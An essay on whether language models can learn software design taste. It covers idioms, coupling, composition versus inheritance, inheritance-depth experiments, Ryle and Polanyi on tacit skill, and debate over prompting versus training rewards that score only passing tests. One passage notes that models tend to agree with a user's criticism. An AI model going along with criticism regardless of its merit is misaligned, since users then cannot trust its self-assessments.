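# Working code and well-designed code: whether language models can learn taste in software design

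## What tests check and what they leave out

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, and it can write programs because much of that text is source code. Programmers have used such models at work since at least 2021, when GitHub introduced Copilot, an assistant that completes code as they type. More recent products are coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run a whole project's code over many steps.

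Most measurements of how well language models program rely on functional tests, small programs that run code on some input and check the output, but not how the code arrives at it. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of this kind for whole projects, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project, and the model succeeds if the project's tests pass after its changes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, puts the leading system at 97% by September 2026. Kadam argues that once nearly every model passes, the tests can no longer be used to judge which code is better.

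Experienced programmers think some working code is better than other working code, and they reject changes on those grounds. Whether language models can learn the norms behind these judgements is a separate question from whether their code runs.

### One function, two versions

Suppose a company stores each invoice as a pair, the customer's name and the day on which payment is due, and wants a list of the customers who are late. Here are two ways to write that in Python:

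```python
def late_customers(invoices, today):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(invoices)):
        if invoices[i][1] < today:
            result.append(invoices[i][0])
    return result
```

```python
def late_customers(invoices, today):
    return [customer for customer, due in invoices if due < today]
```

A test might supply the invoices ("Ada", 3) and ("Ben", 9), set today to day 5, and expect a list containing only Ada. Both versions pass, and they return the same result for any other list of such pairs, including an empty one.

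A reviewer would probably send the first version back. It loops over positions in the list, although Python can loop over the items directly, and a reader can't tell from `[1]` and `[0]` that they mean the due date and the customer. If somebody later inserts the issue date between the name and the due date, the first version keeps running and reports nearly every customer as late, because position 1 now holds the wrong date, while the second version stops immediately with an error.

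The shorter version uses two of the nine Python idioms that Zhang, Xing and colleagues identified by comparing Python's grammar with Java's in *Making Python Code Idiomatic by Automatic Refactoring Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2022). They observe that the clumsier forms look much like code in other languages, so a newcomer can write them without learning anything new. In a timing test that they call anecdotal, the idiomatic forms ran between 1.09 and 2.07 times as fast.

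### Idiom, principle and taste

An idiom is the customary way to express something in a given language or codebase. Python programmers call code that follows their idioms "Pythonic", and *Does Coding in Pythonic Zen Peak Performance?* (2022) describes the 19 principles known as the Zen of Python as part of the community's shared sense of style. Many idioms are small enough for a program to check. Zhang and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for fixed patterns in a program's syntax, and for six of the nine idioms it checked, every violation it flagged was real.

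Design principles are larger-scale maxims about how to divide a program into parts, such as "one responsibility per class", "do not write the same thing twice" or "favour composition over inheritance". *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small C++ projects to test whether models follow such principles. In one project, the model has to extend a function called `add` from whole numbers to several other numeric types over three successive requests. Of the 23 model set-ups tested, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type instead of using a template, which is a single definition that the compiler adapts to each type.

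Both solutions pass all the functional tests, so Zhu and colleagues added a structural check, which automatically examines how the code is built. The copies fail this check because each new type would need another copy. Across the whole benchmark, 64 of 483 outcomes (13%) passed every functional test but failed the structural check. Zhu and colleagues designed each project to contain a tempting shortcut, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the same thing happens in everyday programming.

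Design taste is the ability to judge which design suits a case, including when to set a principle aside. In the `add` example, the four one-line copies are easy to read, and a sensible reviewer might leave them alone if nobody will ever need a fifth type. The template also has a drawback, because it accepts any type that supports `+`, so `add` would also join two pieces of text. In the benchmark, the types are requested one after another, which is a fair reason to expect more of them, so the template is probably right. But a person made that judgement when writing the structural check, and the check only tests whether the code has the chosen design.

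*Code Smell*, a page on an early programmers' wiki, describes experienced developers as having a "feel" for design that lets them sense the quality of code without working through a detailed argument. This is testimony, and it flatters the developers, but it suggests why taste is harder to define than idiom.

### The vocabulary of structure

Most of the terms reviewers use for structure are decades older than language models. Coupling and cohesion come from *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974), a paper on dividing programs so that they are easy to change.

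Coupling is how much one part of a program depends on the details of another. In an example from the 1974 paper, a module that reads a line from a terminal finds the terminal's address in a variable belonging to the module that fetches commands. A third module that needs to read from another terminal has to overwrite that variable, and the command module then reads from the wrong terminal. Passing the address in as an argument solves the problem. Variables shared by all modules are worse. If $M$ modules share $N$ variables, Stevens and colleagues count $N \times M(M-1)$ paths along which a change or an error can travel, so three modules sharing 25 variables have 150.

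In *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers*, Saad, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with a Java class that is passed the object it depends on, then increase the coupling by making the class create that object itself.

Cohesion is how closely the contents of one part belong together. A module that only computes a square root is highly cohesive. A module with almost no cohesion might hold four unrelated instructions that somebody moved there because they kept appearing together. If one caller needs to read from tape where the module reads a card, changing the module breaks every other caller. Stevens and colleagues point out that such modules can come from an effort to gather up duplicate code. Removing repetition helped in the `add` example but can do harm elsewhere, and the rule "do not write the same thing twice" is not enough to tell the two situations apart.

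A code smell is a visible pattern in code that often signals a design problem, such as the same ten lines pasted into three files. The programmer Kent Beck coined the term, and *Code smells, explained* (Bergmann, 2026) quotes the definition by Beck's co-author Martin Fowler, "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the system". The wiki's contributors treat a smell as a reason to look closer and allow that the code may turn out to be fine.

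Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing the program's observable behaviour (Fowler, 2004, *Definition Of Refactoring*). Turning the first invoice function into the second is a small example. Programmers run functional tests after a refactoring to check that they have broken nothing. If all went well, the tests give the same result as before, so they cannot show that the refactoring improved anything.

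Refactoring should improve maintainability, which is how easily people can understand, change and extend the code later. O'Reilly's *What is maintainability?* describes two systems that give identical output for identical input, though one is easy to modify and the other is nearly impossible to understand. arc42, a reference site on software architecture, reproduces the international standard on software quality, which defines maintainability in terms of the people meant to maintain the code. By that definition, the same code can be more maintainable for one team than for another.

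### An early measurement

Pudari and Ernst (2023), in *From Copilot to Pilot*, were among the first to ask how far up this scale a model could get. They tested GitHub Copilot in its original form, which ran on OpenAI's Codex, a descendant of GPT-3. They also arranged the demands on a programming assistant in a hierarchy and used a sorting routine to illustrate it:

| Level | What the assistant must manage | The sorting example |
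|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Code without syntax or compilation errors | Any valid fragment, even one that sorts nothing |
| Correctness | Code that does the task | A bubble sort that swaps items through a temporary variable |
| Idioms | The customary forms of the language | The same sort, with Python's one-line swap |
| Code smells | No common bad practices | The same sort, which now stops once the list is in order |
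| Design | Suitable choices for the file and the whole system | A faster algorithm, such as quicksort |

This rough ordering is useful because rules for detecting problems get harder to write closer to the design level. The sorting example is less convincing, because a Python programmer would use the built-in sort. The choice between bubble sort and quicksort is also more about speed, which can be measured, than about how to divide a program into parts.

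At the idiom level, Pudari and Ernst tested Copilot on 25 Python idioms that are popular in open-source projects. To imitate a novice who does not know the idiom, they typed as little code as possible and a comment describing the task, then compared Copilot's suggestions with the accepted form. Copilot's first suggestion was idiomatic in 2 of the 25 cases. The idiom appeared lower in the top ten suggestions in 8 cases and did not appear at all in the other 15. They ran a parallel test on 25 JavaScript practices recommended in Airbnb's style guide, and Copilot's first suggestion followed the practice in 3 cases.

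They did not measure design. Copilot could not take several files as input at the time, so it had no access to the structure that a design decision would have to fit.

Copilot was closed to outsiders, so Pudari and Ernst could only guess why it did poorly on idioms. They suggested that idiomatic forms may be rarer in public code. Counts by Zhang and colleagues fit that explanation badly for the most famous idiom, the list comprehension (the bracketed form in the second invoice function). In 7,638 popular Python repositories, list comprehensions outnumber the loops they could replace by about thirteen to one, yet none of Copilot's ten suggestions included one. But popular repositories may be tidier than most of the code Codex was trained on.

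These figures, including the 92%, no longer reliably describe what models do. Kadam measured thirteen models current in 2026 and found that maintainability rises with general capability. The hierarchy is still useful for identifying which kind of failure a study has found.

### How a model comes to write code

Developers train coding models in stages, and the details vary between companies. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one complete sequence.

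In pretraining, and in a similar later round called mid-training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. The Qwen Team used GitHub code in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion tokens of it kept whole repositories together so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. The team also included pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and people's reviews of them. The training data therefore includes both good and bad structure, and some criticism of the bad. It also includes a lot of unidiomatic code. Where Python allows the short comparison `a <= b <= c`, Zhang and colleagues found the longer form two times out of three.

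The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of the behaviour it wants. The Qwen Team kept worked solutions only if they passed an automated check that ran them. It also used preferences, sampling several answers to each request and having a separate model compare them in pairs and rank them. This ranking could in principle take a program's structure into account, but the criteria the Qwen Team names are factual accuracy, usefulness for the task and conversational style, which describe a good reply more than a well-organised program.

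The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the standard scoring rule for software agents gives a reward of 1 if the code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

When the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests, training does not favour well-designed programs over badly designed ones that also pass. Common training methods compare each attempt with others at the same task. In the simplest form, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ is weighted by $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. A cleanly organised program and one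 made of pasted copies both get +0.75 if they pass, and the model learns to produce more of each. If all 16 pass, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however much the programs differ in quality. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also uses groups of 16 and filters out those in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed does not teach a model good design, because that share still measures only the program's output. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) tried this in place of the all-or-nothing rule, and the resulting models were not reliably better even at passing tests. Developers also add penalties to the reward, but these mostly concern how the agent works. The Qwen Team penalises attempts that run too long and requests to outside tools that break the required format,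 and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalties for non-standard conduct during an attempt. An agent can avoid all of these penalties and still write a program full of duplicated code.

A reward that ignores structure doesn't necessarily make structure worse. On a long task, messy code may hinder the model that wrote it before the tests run, and training would then indirectly favour tidier habits. Kadam's thirteen models at least show that capability and maintainability can rise together, although the comparison doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. But the indirect pressure applies only to problems that arise before the task ends. In the `add` example, the pasted copies cause no trouble until somebody needs another numeric type, and by then the model has already received its reward. Some developers have begun to score more than test results. Xiaomi, for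 example, compares the solutions in a group with one another.

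## Composition over inheritance, and what it would mean to have learned it

"Favour composition over inheritance" is advice for a programmer who wants new code to reuse the behaviour of an existing class. A class is a blueprint for objects, which combine data with functions, called methods, that work on the data. With inheritance, the programmer declares the new class (the subclass) to be a kind of the old one (the superclass). The subclass then has all the superclass's methods, and the programmer can override any of them by writing a replacement. With composition, the new class holds an object of the old class in a variable and calls that object's methods.

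### Where the maxim comes from

The maxim "Favor object composition over class inheritance" comes from *Design Patterns* (1994), in which Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides catalogued 23 standard solutions to problems in object-oriented programming. Lee (2025), in *When did people favor composition over inheritance?*, calls the phrase a thought-terminating cliché and goes back to the page and a half of argument that leads up to it.

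The complaint behind the principle is older than the book. In *Designing Reusable Classes*, Johnson and Foote (1988) wrote that programmers often overuse inheritance because it is so powerful. Some user-interface systems made a window a kind of rectangle. Johnson and Foote thought a window should have a rectangle as one of its parts, since some windows have other shapes and moving makes more sense for a window than for a geometric value. In Smalltalk, the language they worked in, classes inherited the ability to scroll, so it was hard to change a window that scrolled vertically into one that scrolled both ways or not at all. Making the scrollbars separate parts removed this difficulty.

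*Design Patterns* gives two main reasons for the advice, one of which is coupling. It calls inheritance "white-box" reuse, because a subclass can depend on the inner workings of its superclass, and composition "black-box" reuse, because the new class uses only the old one's public methods. Gamma still held to the advice ten years after the book, when Venners (2005) interviewed him for *Design Principles from Design Patterns*. He called inheritance brittle, because a programmer writing a subclass easily makes assumptions about when the superclass will call an overridden method.

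The other reason is flexibility. A program can replace an object that another object holds while it runs, but the programmer fixes an inheritance relationship when writing the code.

Lee argues that some of these reasons have held up better than others. Java lets the author of a class hide its internals from subclasses, and Python lets any code look inside an object it holds, so the contrast between white and black boxes depends partly on the language and partly on whether programmers choose to leave an object's internals alone. Many programmers now also prefer designs that a compiler can check before the program runs, which makes swapping parts at run time less attractive than it was in 1994.

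The maxim is about inheriting code, so programmers can follow it and still use inheritance. In the designs Gamma recommends, the small parts usually inherit from an interface, which is a list of methods that a class must provide, and each part has its own code for those methods.

### Twelve subclasses or seven parts

Suppose a company's program produces reports in four formats (PDF, HTML, CSV and plain text) and sends them to three destinations (a file, an email address or a printer). Here is part of a version that uses inheritance:

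```python
class PdfReport(Report):
    def render(self):
        return make_pdf(self.rows)

class PdfEmailReport(PdfReport):
    def publish(self):
        send_email(self.render())

class HtmlReport(Report):
    def render(self):
        return make_html(self.rows)

class HtmlEmailReport(HtmlReport):
    def publish(self):
        send_email(self.render())
```

The full program needs 12 subclasses like `PdfEmailReport`, one for each combination, plus the four format classes they inherit from. The line that sends an email appears in four of the 12, so a change to how the company sends email requires four edits. Grouping the classes by destination first would mean repeating the code for each format instead. Python allows a class to have two superclasses, which would remove the repeated code, but the programmer would still have to define a class for every combination.

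With composition, a report holds one object that knows a format and another that knows a destination:

```python
class Report:
    def __init__(self, rows, fmt, destination):
        self.rows = rows
        self.fmt = fmt
        self.destination = destination

    def publish(self):
        self.destination.deliver(self.fmt.render(self.rows))

Report(rows, Pdf(), Email()).publish()
```

This version needs seven parts (four formats and three destinations), plus the `Report` class that joins them. In general, $f$ formats and $d$ destinations require $f \times d$ subclasses under inheritance and $f + d$ parts under composition. A fifth format would require three new subclasses under inheritance or one new part under composition. Both versions produce the same reports, so they pass the same functional tests.

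The advantage disappears when there are too few formats or destinations. With two formats and two destinations, both counts are four. With four formats and only one destination, inheritance needs four subclasses and composition needs five parts.

Functions are a simpler option that, as Lee points out, the maxim leaves out. Many languages let a program pass them around like any other value. If nothing else in the program needs a `Report` object, `send_email(make_pdf(rows))` is enough, and a reviewer might reasonably prefer it to either set of classes.

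### A set that miscounts

In the reporting program, inheritance wastes effort. In a well-known example from Joshua Bloch's book *Effective Java*, it produces a wrong answer. Bloch (2022), in *You should favor composition over inheritance in Java. Here's why*, wants a set that counts how many times a program has tried to add an element. `HashSet`, Java's standard set, has two methods for adding elements, `add` for one and `addAll` for a whole collection. The obvious solution is to inherit from `HashSet` and override both. This is a shortened version with simpler names:

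```java
class CountingSet<E> extends HashSet<E> {
    int added = 0;

    @Override public boolean add(E item) {
        added++;
        return super.add(item);
    }

    @Override public boolean addAll(Collection<? extends E> items) {
        added += items.size();
        return super.addAll(items);
    }
}
```

If a program adds three elements with a single call to `addAll`, the count is 6. The new `addAll` first adds 3 to the count, then passes the elements to `HashSet`'s own `addAll`, which calls `add` once for each element. Because the object is a `CountingSet`, each of those calls runs the overriding `add`, which adds 1 to the count, for another 3.

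A test that adds three elements one at a time expects 3 and gets 3, so it passes. A more careful tester would also try `addAll` and find the mistake, so functional tests can catch this particular fault.

The tests can't catch what is wrong with the quickest repair, which is to delete the new `addAll`. The inherited one then calls the overriding `add` three times, so the count is correct and every test passes. But this only works because `HashSet`'s `addAll` happens to call `add`, which Java's documentation doesn't guarantee. If a later version of Java inserted the elements directly, a call to `addAll` would leave the count at 0, even though nobody had changed `CountingSet`.

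Bloch solves the problem with composition. The counting class holds an ordinary set in a private variable and passes each request on to it. When the inner set's `addAll` calls `add`, it calls the inner set's `add`, which does no counting, so the total is 3 regardless of how `HashSet` implements `addAll`. The same class can also count additions to any other kind of set.

Composition also protects against methods added to the superclass later. Suppose a program's security depends on a collection rejecting certain elements, and the programmer has overridden every insertion method to check for them. If the next release of the superclass adds another insertion method, the subclass inherits it without the check. Bloch says Java's developers had to fix several security holes of this kind when they fitted two old classes, `Hashtable` and `Vector`, into the newer collections library.

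Composition has modest drawbacks. To offer everything a set offers, Bloch writes 16 methods that only pass requests on. He puts them in a reusable class called `ForwardingSet`, and the counting class inherits from it, so the standard demonstration of composition itself uses inheritance. Composition also works badly in programs where the inner object gives other objects a reference to itself so that they can call it later, because those calls bypass the wrapper.

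### When inheritance is right

Bloch's test is that class B should inherit from class A only if every B really is an A. The `Properties` class in Java's own library fails this test. It is a table meant to hold only text, but it inherits from `Hashtable`, which accepts any type of object, so a program can use the inherited methods to add things that aren't text. The table then can't be saved. By the time Java's designers noticed, too many programs relied on this behavior for them to change it.

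"Is a" is a loose phrase, as the window that was a rectangle shows. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), made it exact. Let $\varphi(x)$ be any property that one can prove about objects $x$ of type $T$ from the specification of $T$. A type $S$ is a subtype of $T$ only if

$$\varphi(y) \text{ is true for every object } y \text{ of type } S.$$

Code written for a $T$ will then still work when it receives an $S$. Matching method names don't guarantee this. A stack and a queue might both have `put` and `get` methods, and a compiler would accept either in place of the other, but after putting in 1 and then 2, `get` returns 2 from a stack and 1 from a queue. Liskov and Wing show that a stack can be a subtype of a bag, because a bag's `get` may return any element, including the newest.

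Wayne's *A better explanation of the Liskov Substitution Principle* turns the condition into a practical check that a subclass passes all the black-box tests written for its superclass. Functional tests can therefore test for part of what makes a use of inheritance sound, if someone thinks to run the superclass's tests on the subclass.

The counting set passes this check, because anything one can prove about a `HashSet` is also true of a `CountingSet`. It fails only at the counting it adds. Substitutability is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the superclass must also be safe to extend. Bloch considers inheritance safe when the same programmers control both classes, or when the superclass was designed and documented for extension.

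That is a lot of work, as Bloch (2022) explains in *Design and document for inheritance*. Whoever writes the class has to document which of its methods call which others, and then keep to that documentation for as long as the class exists. Bloch recommends testing the class by writing about three subclasses, at least one of them by someone else, and forbidding inheritance from ordinary classes that haven't been prepared this way.

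Inheritance can save a great deal of code when the superclass is designed for it. In the Smalltalk library that Johnson and Foote describe, the class `Collection` defines methods for selecting and transforming elements, all in terms of one method that visits each element in turn. A programmer adding a new kind of collection writes that one method and inherits the rest. Because `Collection` exists for this purpose, using composition instead would mean writing forwarding methods for no benefit.

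Tempero, Yang and Noble (2013) analysed 93 open-source systems in *What Programmers do with Inheritance in Java*. They found that programs used at least two thirds of inheritance relationships for substitution, passing a subclass object where the code expected the superclass. They could not tell whether the objects also behaved as Liskov and Wing require. In half the systems, at least 22% of the inheritance relationships between classes served only to reuse code, without any substitution. Composition could have replaced these, but the researchers had no way to judge whether the change would have been worth the effort.

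Preferring composition to inheritance has since become more fashionable. Jackson (2026) writes in *Beyond Objects* that programmers have largely abandoned inheritance in favour of delegation, which is close to composition.

### What the experiments measured

In the 1990s several researchers tested whether inheritance makes programs harder to maintain. They varied its depth, the number of steps from the top class of a hierarchy to the bottom one.

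Daly, Brooks and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating inheritance depth on the maintainability of object-oriented software*, timed students and recent graduates as they added a class to small C++ programs. Each program had a version with inheritance and a "flat" version without it. People working with three levels of inheritance were significantly faster than those working with the flat version. People working with five levels were slower on average than those working with the flat version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

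Two replications did not reproduce the original result for the three-level program. In 1998, Cartwright gave five students that program and five a flat version, and those with the flat version needed 40% less time. Deligiannis, Shepperd and colleagues (2002), in *A Review of Experimental Investigations into Object-Oriented Technology*, note that the two least experienced students were both in the inheritance group, which matters a good deal in groups this small. Harrison and colleagues (2000), in *Experimental assessment of the effect of inheritance on the maintainability of object-oriented systems*, had 48 students work on paper and scored their answers for correctness. The students found the flat programs easier to modify than those with three or five levels. They also found the flat version easier to understand than the three-level one, but inheritance made no difference to understanding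 the larger program.

In *A Controlled Experiment on Inheritance Depth as a Cost Factor*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (2003) used a longer Java program that displays stock-exchange data, in versions with zero, three and five levels of inheritance. Unlike Daly and colleagues, they gave everyone a class diagram. When 57 graduate students added two new displays, the zero-level group was significantly faster than the other two. Among 58 undergraduates, the five-level group was slowest at adding the first display, and the other groups took about equally long. The five-level group was fastest on the second display because its members could copy the class they had just written and change a few lines. Some weaker students in that group had dropped out by then, which exaggerates its lead.

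Prechelt and colleagues concluded that depth was the wrong thing to measure. They pooled the average times of 16 groups from their own experiments, those of Daly and colleagues, and Cartwright's, and looked for what best accounted for the time people took to add a class. If $m$ is the number of methods a person has to understand for the task, the average time in minutes was roughly

$$t = 6.9m + 28.$$

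This formula explains 84% of the variation between groups, while inheritance depth alone explains 10%. In the stock-exchange program, adding the first display required understanding 13 methods in the flat version and 17 in the five-level version. The formula predicts about 118 minutes for the flat version and 145 for the five-level one. Prechelt and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. If it is right, composition has no automatic advantage, because a program made of many small parts can also require a reader to understand many methods.

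None of these experiments tested the maxim. The researchers made the flat versions by copying inherited code into each class, which roughly doubled the length of the stock-exchange program. A programmer who follows the maxim would move the shared code into separate objects. Deligiannis and colleagues object that nobody trying to avoid inheritance would flatten a program this way. They also point out that Daly and colleagues made a director a kind of technician in their hierarchy, so their experiment tested a doubtful use of inheritance. The case for the maxim therefore rests on arguments and examples like Bloch's.

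In the study by Prechelt and colleagues, most of the people who worked with the flat program thought it used too little inheritance, including the graduate students who had been faster with it than their classmates were with the other versions. This is a warning about taste, because programmers' opinions of a design don't measure how quickly they can change it.

### Six abilities

A programmer, or a language model, could have learned the maxim in several senses. The reporting program separates them:

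| Ability | What it involves in the reporting program |
|---|---|
| State the maxim | Explaining, when asked, why composition is often better than inheritance |
| Recognise a breach | Looking at the 12 subclasses and seeing that formats and destinations vary separately |
| Apply it when told | Turning the 12 subclasses into seven parts after a request to use composition |
| Apply it untold | Separating formats from destinations after a request that only describes the reports |
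| Withhold it | Choosing a function call or a subclass where that serves better |
| Keep to it as the program grows | Fitting in later requests without undoing the separation |

Someone can have one of these abilities without another. They might spot the repeated email code during a review and still write it when working alone under pressure. A request to "use composition" identifies the relevant principle for the model, so a test of whether the model applies the maxim on its own has to leave it out of the prompt. Pudari and Ernst tested idioms this way, giving Copilot only a description of each task. Their results don't show whether the model could have stated the idioms it failed to use.

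Knowing when not to apply the maxim depends on knowing the situation. If the company only ever saves its reports to a file, there is little reason to have destination objects. If it uses a reporting library that provides a class to extend, with one method to fill in for the body of the report, then the library is designed for subclassing and wrapping the class would be awkward. A model that produced seven parts in both cases would have learned to follow the maxim without learning when it applies.

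Growth tests whether the design survives requests that its author didn't foresee. Suppose the company asks for encrypted PDFs in its emails. The quick change is a line in the `Email` class that checks whether the format is PDF and encrypts it if so. The program then works, but the email code now depends on a detail of the formats, and the next special case will probably go in the same place. A change that keeps the design would add an eighth part, which wraps any format and encrypts its output:

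```python
Report(rows, Encrypted(Pdf()), Email()).publish()
```

If encryption became an option for every report, the inheritance version would need 24 subclasses.

### Why stating the maxim is not enough

A model that has read a great deal about programming has seen the maxim and its justification many times, so it can very likely repeat them. Two philosophers give reasons to think that repeating them is only weak evidence of the other abilities.

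In a 1945 address, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle criticised the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then carrying it out. He argued that a skilled performance needs no "shadow-act" of contemplating rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains "knowing that" in this narrow sense as considering instructions, such as recipes, to guide one's actions.

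Ryle's main argument is a regress. Considering a rule is something people do well or badly. If doing it well always required considering another rule, considering that rule well would require a third, and nobody could begin. *Acting automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives the example of an instruction manual, which is useless to a reader who doesn't already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one.

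The same thing happens with the maxim "favour composition". It doesn't specify when, so one might add "when two things vary independently". Somebody then has to decide whether formats and destinations do, and perhaps the company only ever prints PDFs. A further rule could cover that case, but at some point the programmer has to look at the program and see what it needs.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they write code, so they may literally consult the maxim. Under Ryle's argument, this could still be useful, but the model would need skill to do it well, and a longer list of rules can't supply all of that skill.

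Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, discusses Jason Stanley's argument, first made with Timothy Williamson, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Stanley and Williamson hold that a person who knows how to do something knows, in a practical way, a fact about how to do it. They don't claim that reciting the fact is enough. On either account, a model could explain composition perfectly and still write the 12 subclasses.

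Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described the opposite case, in which someone has a skill but cannot put it into words. He called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve whose curvature, for a given angle of imbalance, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi thought maxims could help people who already had some practical grasp of an art but could not replace that grasp.

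The history of the maxim fits his account, because programmers could apply the norms before they had a text to quote. Johnson and Foote remarked in 1988 that Smalltalk programmers widely used techniques for designing reusable classes that hardly anyone had written down. They set out to record these techniques so that newcomers could learn faster, but still said that the work required "judgement, experience, and taste". Asking a model to explain its design is therefore a poor test of whether it has learned the maxim, since it may explain a bad design well or produce a good one without explaining it.

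### Is reliable behaviour enough?

One might object that this makes taste sound more mysterious than it is. People trust a colleague's designs without looking inside the colleague's head. If a model reliably recognised breaches of the maxim, applied it without a reminder, set it aside in the right cases and kept its programs in order as they grew, it is hard to see what else the model could lack.

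Ryle would have agreed with much of this. He located intelligence in the performance itself and saw no need for a hidden act behind it. He did not reduce skill to mechanical habit, though Tanney notes in *Volume Introduction* that critics often accuse him of this. A company that wants maintainable software also has no obvious reason to care whether a model has any feeling for elegance, as long as its designs are good.

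"Reliably" is hard to test because any test covers a limited number of cases, and quite different dispositions can produce the same results on them. A model that always chose composition would pass every test in which composition was the right answer. A model that remembered reporting programs with separate formats and destinations from its training data could pass a test that used one, but would not notice the same structure in a game with four weapons and three vehicles. Neither model has taste. Testing the first on a case where inheritance is better would reveal this, as would testing the second on an unfamiliar case.

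The objection is therefore right about what taste consists of, at least for predicting what code a model will write. But the relevant behaviour includes what the model would do in cases nobody has tried, and a good score on familiar cases is weak evidence about those. Tests of Bloch's repaired counting set have the same limitation. The repaired set and the version built by composition both give the right count in every test anyone can run today, but only the version built by composition would still be right after a change to `HashSet`.

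## Four views on whether models can learn design taste

Suppose somebody asks a coding agent to add emailing to the reporting program, and the agent writes `PdfEmailReport`, `HtmlEmailReport` and the rest of the 12 subclasses. There are four common views of this result. One is that the agent would have produced the seven parts if the request had asked for a good design. Another is that it never learned to produce them unasked, because its training gave both versions equal credit. A third is that nobody told the agent the company was about to add more formats, which is what makes the seven parts better. The fourth is that the 12 subclasses do no harm, because other agents will maintain them and no person will read them.

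These explanations are compatible, and some people hold two at once. But they imply different responses: a better prompt, a different training reward, a person in charge of the design, or no change.

### Models have the taste and must be asked for it

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a mostly critical article on the website of the consultant John D. Cook. It describes working with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, mainly in Python. The agent often wrote two or three times as much code as the task needed. It let files grow past 10,000 lines, wrote similar helper functions in different modules, and gave functions 10 to 20 arguments that might have belonged together in one object.

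But when the writer objected that some functions used abstractions that fitted the subject badly, the model agreed and identified the fault, saying the code was "naming implementation mechanics instead of stating intent". GPT-5.6 at its Ultra setting also created a good object design for one hard problem after the writer asked it to examine the problem closely.

In both cases the model seems to have had an ability it wasn't using. A likely reason is that models learn from code of every quality, so a plain request gets typical code, and a model needs further prompting to write as a careful programmer would.

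METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with code quality, and does not attribute the rejections to a limit on what the models can do. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy goes further in a 2026 interview, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*. He says that when agents fail, it largely feels like a "skill issue" on the user's side, but he was talking about agents in general, not about design.

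The article on Cook's site also shows that getting a model to simplify its code can take a lot of work. In one session the agent spent half an hour writing a few hundred lines, and the writer then needed four hours to get it to shorten and simplify them. At other times the agent failed completely at a simplification. The model's diagnosis of its own abstractions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writer had already complained about them and models often agree with criticism.

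If the programmer must say "separate the formats from the destinations", the programmer has made the design decision and the model has only carried it out. If the view is right, even a general request, such as "make this easy to change later", should bring a model most of the way to what an expert would write, with no further training. A model shown two working designs, with no hint about which is better, should also usually pick the one experts prefer.

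### Training rewards the wrong thing

Prompting can't bring out taste that a model never acquired, and several researchers think current training does too little to reward it. In *SWE-IF* (originally titled *Vibe Checker*), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding models for passing tests steers them towards an incomplete idea of quality. They wrote 30 coding instructions that a program can check and suggest using those checks as a reward.

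In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose the same refactorings as a project's own developers, and they offer the benchmark as a possible training signal. They infer that ordinary training already captures some human preferences, because models that do better on other coding benchmarks also tend to do better on this one. In a short summary of the paper, they conclude that future agents need "better taste, not just better code-writing ability".

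Karpathy blames users for many of the failures of agents, but he is harsher about the code they write. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him describing bloat, copy-paste and brittle abstractions, and saying "it works, but it's just really gross". In Dubach's own reading, nothing fundamental prevents the AI companies from training models for taste, but they haven't done it yet.

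Beyond the Prior's blog post *Why LLMs (still) lack taste* gives a fuller account of what such training would involve. It defines taste as the ability to choose the best option from a set of correct ones. In software, that means choosing between two programs that both pass their tests and picking the one that will cause fewer problems six months later. The post quotes a programmer, Matheus Lima, who as a junior reviewer would read a change and think it seemed fine, because he hadn't yet lived through enough failures to recognize a bad design. After 16 years, something in a bad change just catches his attention. On this account, taste comes from seeing what happened to earlier code in a particular setting, and lists of rules are a poor substitute because the rules often conflict and the right one depends on the setting.

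Reinforcement learning does give a model experience, but the reward usually arrives before a poor design has caused any trouble. One remedy would be to make training tasks longer. A model that wrote the 12 subclasses would then have to add a fifth format, and its reward would depend on how well that went.

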